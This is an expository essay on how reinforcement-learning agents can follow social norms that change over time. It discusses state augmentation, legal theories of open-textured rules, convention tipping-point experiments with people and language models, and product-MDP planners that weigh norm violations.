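# Nonstationary Rewards for Social Norms: How Agents Can Follow Norms That Change

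## Rewards, norms and what it means for a reward to change

A social norm is a shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or not, which the members of a community uphold by reacting to violations. Queueing and keeping quiet in a cinema are examples. Robots and software agents that work among people constantly encounter such norms. Designers usually get agents to respect them through reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. The designer sets the rewards so that compliance earns more than violation.

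Rewarding compliance works well enough as long as someone can say what compliance is, but usually nobody can do so completely. No community writes its norms out in full. People settle many cases only when they arise, and sometimes change their minds about settled ones. An agent that learned last year's norm may then keep receiving disapproval for behaviour that used to be fine. Most of the mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward rule, which makes changing norms difficult to handle. How difficult depends on how the designer describes the problem.

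### The robot at the lift door

Suppose a hospital robot is carrying supplies between floors, and the lift arrives with someone already in it. The robot can share the lift, which saves time and earns a reward of +1, or wait for an empty one, which earns 0. If people in the hospital disapprove of robots sharing, the passenger objects, which subtracts 5 from the reward for sharing and leaves 1 − 5 = −4. At first everyone accepts sharing, but one day they stop. The best action then changes from sharing (+1 against 0) to waiting (0 against −4), even though the lift, the passenger and the robot's load look the same as before. Sharing when people object is the worse mistake, because it loses 4 compared with waiting, while waiting when nobody minds loses only 1.

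The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states *s*, which are the situations the agent can be in, a set of actions *a*, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action *a* in state *s*, and the reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to that step. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Solving the MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward, where the total is R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) and so on to the last step. If a task has no natural end, designers give later rewards progressively less weight to keep the total finite. At the lift door, the state is "occupied lift" and the actions are "share" and "wait".

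Under the Markov assumption, once the present state and action are given, the next state and the reward do not depend on anything earlier. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls this "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state", because the state must record everything about the past that affects the future. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not had it yet. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the same delivery earns a reward on one occasion and nothing on another. Adding a variable for "order outstanding" to the state removes this inconsistency. Researchers call this state augmentation.

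A reward function is stationary if it always gives the same value for the same state and action. The rewards an agent collects can still vary, because the agent moves through different states. Statisticians use the word differently, for a series of measurements whose distribution stays the same over time. In reinforcement learning, as *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) points out, it means that the environment is fixed, so a given policy has the same value whenever the agent follows it.

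A problem is nonstationary when its reward function changes from one time step to the next (R_t ≠ R_{t+1}). *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) applies the term more widely, to a change in any component that matters for the decision, including the transition probabilities, goals and constraints. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that in a stationary MDP, one typically assumes a policy that does not vary with time. If the norm at the lift door changes from sharing to waiting, no such policy is best both before and after the change.

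### From disapproval to a number

To fit this framework, a norm has to be written as a function. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) writes each norm as a function that takes an agent's whole history of states and actions and returns 0 or 1, and lets the norms modify the agent's reward. The function needs the history because whether an action is acceptable can depend on earlier events, as when someone leaves a shop with a coat and it matters whether they paid for it.

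People enforce the classification through sanctions, which are any reactions that signal disapproval. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) includes everything from frowns and gossip to imprisonment. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University lists mockery, criticism and exclusion from cooperation alongside physical and material penalties. The essay uses the term "classification institution" for whatever a group treats as settling which behaviour is acceptable, such as a court or plain custom. When the institution is custom, an outsider can discover the classification only by watching what people do, avoid and punish, or by asking them.

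Put together, these give a compliance reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, a simulated community where a newcomer has to work out a hidden norm, use about the simplest form possible:

reward = task reward − λω

Here ω is 1 if the agent's action draws a sanction and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. The lift example has the same form, with a task reward of 1 for sharing and λ = 5.

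Strictly speaking, this formula pays the agent for avoiding sanctions, which is a little different from paying it to comply. In *NormGym* the two coincide, because every violation draws a public sanction at once. In an actual hospital people may disapprove and say nothing. If passengers merely got tired of objecting, the robot's reward for sharing would climb back to +1 while the hospital disapproved as much as ever. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay keeps the two apart for this reason. It defines normative competence as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviour and adjust later conduct, and reserves "compliance" for keeping to the community's classifications even where a violation would probably go unpunished. The lift example assumes an objection every time, so that a change in the reward really does track a change in the norm. (Leibo and colleagues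 doubt that a sanction is best understood as a number at all, but most of the methods for following norms treat it as one.)

### Three explanations for one objection

Suppose the robot has shared lifts for weeks, earning +1 each time, and today it shares one and gets −4. Its reward seems to have changed, and there are at least three possible explanations.

The rule may be unchanged but depend on something the robot cannot detect. Suppose the hospital has always disapproved of robots sharing a lift with a patient on a trolley, but the robot's sensors register only that a lift is occupied. Until today, every passenger happened to be a member of staff. When the robot first rides with a patient, it encounters a part of the rule that was always in force, much like the coffee robot that had no record of the order.

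The rule may instead have had a gap. Say the custom is that robots may share if they don't get in anyone's way, and the robot has only ever carried linen. Today it is carrying a bin of clinical waste, and nobody has considered whether riding with that next to a passenger counts as getting in the way. The passenger objects, the ward manager agrees, and from then on robots with waste bins wait, while robots with linen can still share. The norm was underspecified, meaning that its wording and precedents did not settle the new case.

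The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that such gaps are unavoidable. Rules must be general to work, but general rules can be ambiguous or conflict in concrete circumstances, and people cannot always predict how the classification institution will rule. A designer who assigned a reward to the waste-bin case before the ruling was guessing, and the ruling changes that guess.

The remaining possibility is that people revised the norm. The passenger is a nurse and the load is linen, the very case that everyone accepted last week, and now they don't. The essay's own examples are laws: there was a time when nobody had to wear a seatbelt and businesses could refuse customers because of their race, and then there were rules against both. Here the classification of a settled case has changed, and this is what happens in the lift example as set up above. (Why communities do this, sometimes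 quite suddenly, is a subject of its own.)

The three cases differ in how far the robot can still rely on its old evidence. If the trouble was an undetected trolley, the weeks of +1s remain correct for staff passengers, and the robot needs a better sensor. If it was a gap, the +1s also remain correct, and the robot has one new case to add. After a revision, all the +1s are misleading, and a robot that keeps trusting them will keep sharing. The robot's record is the same in all three cases, a run of +1s followed by a −4, so the robot can't tell from the −4 alone which case it is in.

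A similar difficulty comes up with individual preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whether a person's reward has changed when they turn down breakfast just after eating it. They find this debatable, and think it strange to say that someone's reward has changed when they have only learned a new fact about the world. But they choose not to draw a general boundary. In their framework, a difference counts as part of the circumstances if the technique for learning rewards can separate it out, and as a change in reward otherwise. This seems right, though it has the odd implication that, in the hospital, the objection on behalf of the patient on the trolley is a change in reward for a robot without a trolley detector but not for a robot with one.

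### Putting the norm into the state

Whether a reward is stationary, then, is relative to the description of the state, and the same goes for a genuine revision. Let the robot's state include one more variable, the norm now in force, which is either "sharing accepted" or "sharing disapproved of". The rewards at an occupied lift are then:

| Norm in force | Share | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing accepted | +1 | 0 |
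| Sharing disapproved of | −4 | 0 |

This table never changes. When people turn against sharing, the robot moves from the upper row to the lower one, and the transition function can handle this as an ordinary change of state, like the arrival of a lift. The best policy is also fixed again: share in the upper row and wait in the lower. This works whenever the possible norms are known and finite in number.

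Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version. For any way of scoring a complete run of events in which rewards change, one can build an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward function whose best policies are exactly the ones that score best. Their construction puts the entire history into the state and gives no reward until the last step, when the reward is the score for the whole run. Some ways of scoring don't require the full history. If each action is judged by the standard in force when the agent takes it, adding the current standard to the state is enough, as in the table.

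Stationarity is easy to achieve and doesn't by itself help the robot learn. A designer could make the reward stationary by adding the date to the state, since "sharing on 3 March" has one fixed reward. But the robot meets 3 March only once, so nothing it learned there would carry over to the 4th. A state that contains the whole history has the same problem. The norm variable is useful because the robot returns to the same row day after day.

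Even when the norm is added to the state, the robot cannot directly observe which norm the passengers are following. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' simulated community, the state consists of the visible situation and the norm, and the newcomer sees only the situation. An MDP whose state the agent cannot fully observe is called partially observable. Here, the agent has to infer the norm from what people do.

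The phrase "the standard in force when the agent takes it" also leaves a choice open. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food for the sake of her health, and later tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Including Alice's current preference in the state does not settle whether the assistant should follow her earlier request or her later one. In the lift example, judging each day's conduct by that day's norm is probably good enough. This is harder to justify once an agent can influence the norm by which people judge it.

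Even where those questions have answers, putting norms into the state has two drawbacks. First, the state gets larger because it has to track every norm at once. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) presents a planner of this kind and reports that the time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of norms. Second, the designer has to supply all the norms and their weights before the agent starts. The two rows in the table above cover only the possibilities somebody thought of. If people in the hospital began objecting to robots that block the corridor while waiting, waiting would no longer be worth 0, and neither row allows for that.

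## Why norms shift: a broken traffic light and a tipping-point experiment

A designer who lists norms in advance will miss some, such as an objection to robots that block the corridor. How much these omissions matter depends on how norms shift. Sometimes a rule's wording handles a situation badly, such as a broken traffic light, although nobody has changed their mind about the rule. At other times a group drops a convention that was working well, and experimenters have made this happen in the laboratory.

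### A red light that stays red

Drivers stop at a red light and wait for green. Arnold and Scheutz (2023) point out in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that this does not mean waiting at a broken light that never changes, or refusing to move when a police officer waves the car on. They use the "spirit" of a norm to mean the often unstated criteria for following it as circumstances change. In another of their examples, a driver is stopped at a red light with no cross traffic, and a fast car is about to crash into the stopped one. Staying put obeys the law, but the law is meant to regulate traffic and avoid harm.

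Suppose a designer trains a self-driving car with a penalty of 100 for crossing on red and 1 for each minute of waiting. The car comes to a broken light that engineers will need an hour to fix. Waiting adds up to a penalty of only 60, so the car waits the full hour, even though people would accept it crossing. If the designer cut the crossing penalty to 50, the car would cross. But it would also cross when police were holding a working light at red for two hours to let a procession through, because that wait adds up to 120. No crossing penalty gets both cases right, since it would have to be below 60 for the car to cross at the broken light and above 120 for it to wait for the procession.

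As with the lift door, the designer could add variables to the state for a failed light, a police officer's signal or a car approaching from behind, but only if someone thought of them before the drive began.

### Rules written before the cases

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a well-known account of why rules have this trouble. Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, discusses a rule against taking vehicles into a park. A motor car is plainly a vehicle. It is less clear whether the rule covers bicycles, aeroplanes or roller skates. Hart calls this uncertainty at the edges the open texture of rules, and he thinks that no amount of careful drafting can remove it. If the world had a finite number of features, and people knew all of them and every way they could combine, then rules could settle every case in advance. (This is more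 or less what a designer needs to know in order to put every norm into the state.)

People do not have that knowledge, and Hart thinks this leaves their aims partly unformed too. Whoever banned cars from the park decided that peace and quiet mattered more than driving there. They did not decide whether it also mattered more than children's enjoyment of electric toy cars, because the question had not occurred to them. Someone who later rules on toy cars has to make that choice, which makes the original aim more definite.

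If Hart is right, an agent that learns from rewards cannot learn the correct value for toy cars before the ruling, because that value does not exist yet. More data on cars and buses would not help. A designer can assign a value anyway. Hart describes the legal version, fixing the meaning of "vehicle" once and for all, and objects that it settles future cases "in the dark".

The broken traffic light fits an objection by another legal scholar, Lon Fuller, better than it fits Hart's account, since nobody doubts that the light is red. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's example, in which some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, yet it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies, even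 in a seemingly clear case, without understanding its purpose. Cases like Fuller's may be more dangerous for a robot than cases where the wording is unclear. A cautious robot might stop and ask whether roller skates count as vehicles, but the wording of "stop at red" gives it no reason to ask at a broken light.

Arnold and Scheutz doubt that more examples of good driving would solve the problem. A learner that only watches what people do cannot tell whether they consider an action obligatory or it merely suits them. Nor can it tell whether an action it never sees is forbidden or just pointless. Praise and blame do not settle this either, because they often come without reasons. Hart makes a similar point about a boy whose father takes off his hat in church and tells him to watch. The boy still has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses, or whether the hat must go under the seat.

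Arnold and Scheutz extend their doubt to language models fine-tuned on human ratings, asking whether 100 examples, or 1,000, or more, would be enough to convey the spirit of "wait for your turn". This part of the argument looks weaker than the rest, because language models learn from more than behaviour and blame. They also learn from text in which people explain what to do at a broken traffic light and why. But if people have not yet decided what to do in a case, that text cannot contain the answer.

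### The reward function as a contract

Economists have studied the same problem in contracts. A "complete contingent contract" would specify what an agent receives for every action in every state of the world, as a reward function R(s, a) is supposed to do. Real contracts fall short because the parties fail to think of everything, drafting takes time, and some facts are impossible to prove to a court. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which looks complete, has no clause for a hurricane that destroys the crop. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, and that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

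Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. One day there is a vase in its path. The reward function contains nothing about vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker on the same terms would walk around the vase, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and that she would probably feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want robots to have something equivalent, a loss attached to any action that the robot predicts a human community would judge wrongful. One way to write this is:

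effective reward = stated reward − c × P(the community would judge the action wrongful)

Here P is the robot's estimate of the probability, and c is the weight the designer gives to such judgments. The formula resembles the compliance reward in *NormGym*, except that it uses a predicted judgment instead of the sanction the agent actually receives. This difference matters in the vase example because the worker avoids the vase even though no one has ever punished her for breaking one.

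The norms that fill the gaps are also incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, so nobody would care about the vase. They then imagine that the vase is sacred and that the patients believe breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. They think loading a community's norms into a robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They recommend that designers give robots the ability to predict what the community will sanction. A worker who cannot work this out alone can ask a lawyer or go to court.

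### Who settles a new case

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay takes its account of classification institutions, such as courts, from a model by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast. The people in the model are self-interested, and order depends on bystanders' willingness to punish wrongdoers. This works only if the bystanders punish the same things, so the group needs a shared classification of behaviour. In small bands of foragers, discussion, mockery and criticism seem to have been enough to produce one. As a group grows, its members' work and backgrounds become more varied, and they disagree about more cases. They then need an identifiable authority, such as a council of elders or a court, to settle those disagreements.

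Such a group needs its classifications to be stable. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) gives the example of one person who gathers berries while another fetches water. Each can specialise only if both are confident that they will still be sharing next week. People who had to ask every morning whether their work was still acceptable would do better to look after themselves. But the group also has to adapt, because new members arrive, people invent new things to do, and the climate or the food supply changes. Hadfield says that bees and ants have stable groups that cannot adapt in this way.

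A recognised institution makes it easier for people to accept a new ruling on one matter and go on relying on everything else, as long as they still trust the institution. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, keeping that trust requires qualities including clarity, generality and neutrality.

This kind of change poses fairly little difficulty for a compliance reward. A ruling on toy cars changes one reward in a single step and leaves the others unchanged, as with the hospital robot's waste bin. How often such steps occur depends mostly on how often new cases arise. An agent that could consult the institution would also learn of the ruling at once, whereas a change in custom is not announced.

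### Rewarding approval itself

Someone might object that none of this requires a changing reward. The designer could give the agent a reward of 1 whenever the community would currently approve of the action, and 0 otherwise. This rule stays the same when the community's views change. It also covers the broken light, the vase and the toy car without a separate entry for each.

The objection is correct. Approval is a fixed function of the situation, the action and the norm in force, which generalizes the norm variable from the lift example. But to use this function, the agent has to predict what the community would approve, and its evidence goes out of date. Suppose the hospital robot has had 100 rides without an objection and estimates the chance of an objection from its whole record. Sharing earns a reward of 1, with 5 subtracted if someone objects. After *k* objections in a row, the robot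 expects sharing to earn 1 − 5*k*/(100 + *k*), which does not reach zero until *k* = 25, so the robot annoys 25 people even though the reward function is stationary throughout.

When nobody has settled a case, the agent has to predict how someone will decide it. It can still estimate the odds, as a lawyer does for a client. The objection has some force here, because the way a community reaches decisions may change more slowly than the decisions themselves. Hadfield similarly argues that AI systems should learn to read a community's institutions and punishments instead of learning a list of norms. She thinks that any of her listeners, dropped into any human community at any time, could work out what was acceptable there. If machines could do the same, their designers could train them in a fairly stable skill. The agent would still need to know how long its latest observations will stay accurate,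 which depends on how fast the community's norms can change.

### Overturning a convention on purpose

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) let groups of people settle on a convention and then tried to overturn it. They recruited 194 people online and assigned them to 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software randomly paired the members of a group and showed both players in a pair the same picture of a face, and each player typed a name for it. If the names matched, both players gained 10 cents; if not, both lost 10 cents, although nobody's total could fall below zero. Players saw what their partner had typed, but they didn't know the group's size and earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed. Every group still quickly settled on a single name.

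Each group also contained some confederates, who followed the experimenters' instructions. Once the others had settled on a name, the confederates all typed a different one, such as "Mary", in every remaining round. Confederates made up less than 25% of the players in five groups and between 25% and 31% in the other five.

The five smaller minorities, of up to 21%, all failed, and by the last round an average of only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name. The five larger minorities each converted a majority of the ordinary players. Those of 25% to 27% won over between 72% and 100%, and the one of 31% won over everyone. In one of the five pairs of groups, the successful minority had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

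Centola and colleagues explain the sharp threshold with a simple model in which each player remembers the names that recent partners used and types the most common one. With a memory of about 12 partners, the model predicts about 80% of players' choices. Suppose that 15% of a group are confederates and everyone else still uses the old name. An ordinary player would switch only if at least 7 of their last 12 partners were confederates, which has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of happening. If 25% are confederates, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each player who switches then exposes others to the new name, making them more likely to switch too. If only a few players switch, they keep meeting people who use the old name and eventually go back to it, as the converts in the failed groups did.

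The 25% figure depends on the set-up, and Centola and colleagues warn against treating it as universal. In their simulations, the threshold rises to about 40% if people remember their last 100 partners, and falls below 10% if people like the new convention twice as much as the old one. A committed minority can still overturn the old convention even if people like it twice as much as the new one.

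### What the players' earnings would have looked like

The payments in this game work like a compliance reward, so we can calculate how a change of convention affects such a reward. If a share *q* of the players use the old name, someone who keeps typing it earns an average of 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10 cents per round. The table applies this formula to a failed minority of 21%, using the average uptake for the failed groups, and to a successful minority of 25%, using the lowest and highest uptake among the minorities of 25% to 27%. It assumes that everyone uses one of the two names.

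| Confederates and final uptake by the others | Before the switch | Just after the switch | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21%, uptake 6% | +10 | +5.8 | +4.9 |
| 25%, uptake 72% | +10 | +5.0 | −5.8 |
| 25%, uptake 100% | +10 | +5.0 | −10 |

Just after the confederates switch, the earnings are nearly the same in all three rows. An agent that noticed only its own earnings would have little idea whether the old name would survive. The games lasted about 45 rounds on average, so the reward can reverse completely within a few dozen interactions per person.

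The reward can also stay the same for a very long time. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* reports simulations with a population of 1,000. A new behaviour took off in fewer than 150 time steps when more than 25% of the population was committed to it, but did not take off within 50,000 steps when fewer than 19% were. Between those figures, the delay depended on the mix of people in the population. A designer who tunes an agent to follow slow, steady changes in norms would be wrong both below 19% and above 25%.

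Choosing a name for a face is a convention and hardly a norm in the full sense. Two players who fail to match lose money automatically, and nobody punishes deviation on the group's behalf. People are also more attached to their real customs than to a name they picked half an hour earlier. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* comes somewhat closer to real norms, with a large laboratory experiment in which a society's preferences change gradually. It tests the theory that pressure to conform creates a threshold beyond which a society moves to a different norm. If the theory is right, people's opinions could shift for a long time before an agent that watched only their behaviour saw much difference.

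### When the players are language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models as players. They tested four models from 2023 and 2024, in populations of 24 copies of a single model. The players chose from a list of ten letters. Each prompt contained the player's last five interactions but did not mention a wider population. With three of the four models, every player was using the same letter by about round 15; the oldest model took longer.

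In the second part, Ashery and colleagues limited the choice to two letters, let a population agree on one, and then added agents that always chose the other. As with people, a large enough minority converted everybody, but the size it needed depended on which letter the population had agreed on. One letter tended to win when populations started from scratch, and displacing it took a larger minority. This preference arose from the interactions, since it appeared even when individual agents had shown none at the start.

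So a group's easy move from one convention to another is poor evidence of how easily it would move back. The number of agents can matter too. In a summary of a 2026 follow-up, NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports that populations of the same model doing the same task can reach opposite outcomes depending on their size. A designer who tests an agent in one simulated community could therefore misjudge how quickly the norms would change in a larger one.

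### Laws, attitudes and handshakes

Ashery and colleagues cite estimates from outside the laboratory that put the minority needed to change a norm as low as 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes and as high as 40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership. Norms also change at different speeds. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* mentions that smoking in public places went from accepted to discouraged, that norms in favour of same-sex marriage spread in many countries, and that shaking hands suddenly became improper when COVID-19 broke out. The first two changes had no single trigger like the pandemic. Laws played a part, but the article regards such laws as the result of changing attitudes and growing social pressure. *The emergence of consensus*, a review of research on how groups come to agree, says attitudes to same-sex relationships changed over several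 decades, and adds that the move from one consensus to another is often swift once it begins. Leibo and colleagues count both court decisions and gradual cultural drift among the causes of norm change.

Same-sex marriage in the United States shows how the law can change while local opinion stays much the same. On 26 June 2015, the Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that every state must license such marriages. A Kentucky county clerk who turned away a same-sex couple was applying state law the day before the ruling, but would have been breaking the law a month later. The clerk's neighbours presumably held much the same opinions on both dates. If an agent in the clerk's position had a reward that combined official penalties and local disapproval, the official part would have reversed almost overnight while the other part barely moved.

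## Adding every norm to the state: the product MDP

An agent in the Kentucky clerk's position could cope with a reversal like *Obergefell* if its state recorded which law was in force, just as the lift robot could cope with change once its state recorded whether people accepted sharing. But most agents have to follow many norms at once, and some norms concern whole sequences of events. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2018), Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University described a planner that handles both complications. It uses a product MDP, in which each state combines a physical state with the status of every norm. The planner is old for this field, but newer systems still use product MDPs and have the same drawbacks.

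### Norms about sequences

Suppose a hospital robot travels between a pharmacy and a ward by lift. After visiting the pharmacy, it must take the lift to the ward, so that medicines arrive promptly. After visiting the ward, it must take the lift anywhere but back to the ward, so that patients can rest. In the lift, the robot's right move depends on where it came from. If the state records only "in the lift", no reward function can make the right behaviour better than every alternative.

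Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, used an abstract version of this example to criticise inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour. For any reward function R(s, a, s′), some best policy always takes the same action in the same state. A robot that always goes from the lift to the ward disturbs the patients on every trip after the first, and one that always goes from the lift to the pharmacy never delivers anything. Tossing a coin in the lift breaks a norm half the time. (Arnold and colleagues give half as the failure rate for all these policies, but it is really the best case.)

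The robot only needs to remember where it came from to get this right. The designer can add this memory by splitting the state "in the lift" into "in the lift from the pharmacy" and "in the lift from the ward". Arnold and colleagues call this "moral splitting", and point out that inverse reinforcement learning does not itself determine which states to split. They acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem.

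Their other objections are more specific to learning from behaviour. They describe a shop where a trinket costs $30 but is worth $60 to the shopper, and a shoplifter who gets caught loses 100. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, buying the trinket gains 30 and stealing it gains 60 − 100*p* on average. Stealing therefore pays better whenever *p* is below 30%, and a machine that learned from shoppers who stole for this reason would learn to steal. A machine also cannot learn much by watching people if they avoid the situations that matter most. A norm against stabbing, for example, exists partly so that nobody has to try stabbing to find out that it is wrong. Arnold and colleagues conclude that machines need explicit norms, written in logic.

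### From a formula to a machine with memory

Kasenberg and Scheutz write norms in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false logic. G means "at every step from now on", F means "at some step, now or later", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". The delivery norm becomes:

G(pharmacy → X(lift ∧ X ward))

In words, whenever the robot is at the pharmacy, it is in the lift at the next step and on the ward at the step after that.

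Software then converts each formula into a Rabin automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. At each time step, the automaton reads which facts are true and either moves to another state or stays put. The delivery norm needs four states: nothing due, lift due next, ward due next, and norm broken. The automaton accepts a run if certain states occur only finitely often and at least one of certain others keeps recurring. It uses this condition because LTL formulas describe behaviour that goes on forever, so a run has no final state to check. For the delivery norm, the condition is equivalent to never entering "norm broken", because the automaton cannot leave that state.

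The planner takes the product of the physical MDP and the automata. Each product state is a list (*s*, *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ), where *s* is the physical state and *q*ᵢ is the state of the automaton for norm *i*. When the robot acts, *s* changes with the usual probabilities, and each automaton updates according to the result. "In the lift, ward due next" and "in the lift, nothing due" are now different states, so the construction does the moral splitting automatically.

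### What it costs to break a norm

When a robot can't obey all its norms, every policy has zero chance of perfect compliance, so a planner that only maximised this chance would treat a minor violation the same as a disastrous one. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot suspend any norm for a time step in exchange for a penalty. The suspended norm's automaton stays in the same state, as if the step had not happened.

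Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, defines the violation cost of a norm as the size of the smallest set of time steps that one must leave out for the norm to hold, with later steps counting for less. The planner minimises the weighted total:

total violation cost = Σᵢ wᵢ Σ γᵗ

Here wᵢ is the weight of norm *i*, the inner sum runs over the steps *t* left out for that norm, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

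Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the planner on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot, with γ = 0.99. Its norms were to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to talk to people while they are speaking (5), to avoid damage to itself (200) and to keep people from injury (40,000). In one scenario, vacuuming up a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle will evaporate in three steps. The penalty for leaving it is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² ≈ 2.97, compared with 200 for vacuuming it up, so the robot waits.

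In another scenario, there is broken glass on the floor, and a person has a 12.5% chance of walking in at each step. Ignoring the glass for even one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage. But if the robot can warn the person, who is probably still on the phone, the average penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass there forever adds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than the penalty of 200 for vacuuming, so the robot warns the person and never cleans up the glass.

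That last decision depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.999, leaving the glass forever would cost 1,000, so the robot would vacuum it up. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that discounting future wrongs is debatable, but without it, an endless violation would have an infinite cost.

### Counting the states

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested at most four norms. The exponential growth in time and memory that they report comes largely from the product MDP, which doubles in size with each two-state automaton added. If norms can also change, the state has to record which version of each norm is in force. For example, a hospital might let robots share lifts with anyone, with staff only, or with nobody, which makes three versions of one norm.

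For a robot with 10,000 physical states, the totals are:

| Number of norms | Two values per norm | Three versions per norm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁶ |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 5.9 × 10⁸ |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10¹³ |

Storing one eight-byte number for each state in the bottom row would take about 84 gigabytes with two values per norm and about 280 terabytes with three versions. The number of actions also grows, because Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot decides at every step whether to keep or suspend each norm. With 20 norms, each physical action becomes 2²⁰, or about a million, combined actions.

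Some of these states can never occur, so a planner can leave them out. For example, the robot cannot be at the pharmacy with the ward due next. Omitting states helps less when the norms concern unrelated matters, because then nearly every combination is possible.

### Short descriptions of large problems

Writing out ten billion states may seem wasteful when the twenty norms fit on a page. A factored MDP avoids this by describing the state with separate variables and giving a short rule for how each one changes. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, use the example of a network of computers, each either working or broken. A network of *m* computers has 2ᵐ states, but the description only needs a rule for how each computer's chance of failing depends on its neighbours and on whether someone reboots it.

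To choose well, the agent also needs a value function, which gives the total reward it can expect from each state onwards. Guestrin and colleagues warn that the value function may have no short description even when the MDP does. A broken computer puts its neighbours at risk at the next step and their neighbours at the step after, so the value of fixing it can depend on the entire network. Similarly, the value of following one norm can depend on the others, because the robot has one battery and can only be in one place at a time. Whether it should go back to clean a room depends on which other norms it has to attend to.

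Approximation can help a lot. Guestrin and colleagues used sums of small functions, each of a few variables, to handle problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states, so the numbers in the table don't by themselves make a problem hopeless. But the quality of the result depends on which small functions the designer chooses, and for some problems no choice works. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* proves that some factored MDPs have no compact policy that comes close to the best one, assuming a widely believed conjecture about the limits of computation. Allender, Arora and colleagues built these examples for the proof, however, and a hospital's norms may well be easier.

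### Adding a norm later

If the hospital adds a 21st norm, Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner has to compute a new policy. It computed the old one before the robot acted, and that policy has no entries for the new states. The old costs are also wrong because they leave out the new norm. Even a new weight for an existing norm can change what the robot should do in states that seem barely related to that norm, as the choice between interrupting a phone call and vacuuming up glass suggests.

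Newer methods can sometimes avoid this. In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) train a single policy that takes an LTL formula as input and can follow formulas that were not in its training. The method builds the automaton as it goes instead of constructing all of it first. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) has the same aim, and contrasts its approach with the many earlier agents that could satisfy only one fixed formula.

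These agents still need someone to write the new norm as a formula, using facts they can already detect. According to *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), which presents another such method, the difficulty comes mainly from the number of ways those facts can combine, and less from the formula's structure.

### Restraining bolts

In 2019, Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced a method aimed specifically at norms, the restraining bolt, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. It gives an agent an extra reward for each formula the agent satisfies. The agent can learn by trial and error, whereas Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner must be given every transition probability beforehand.

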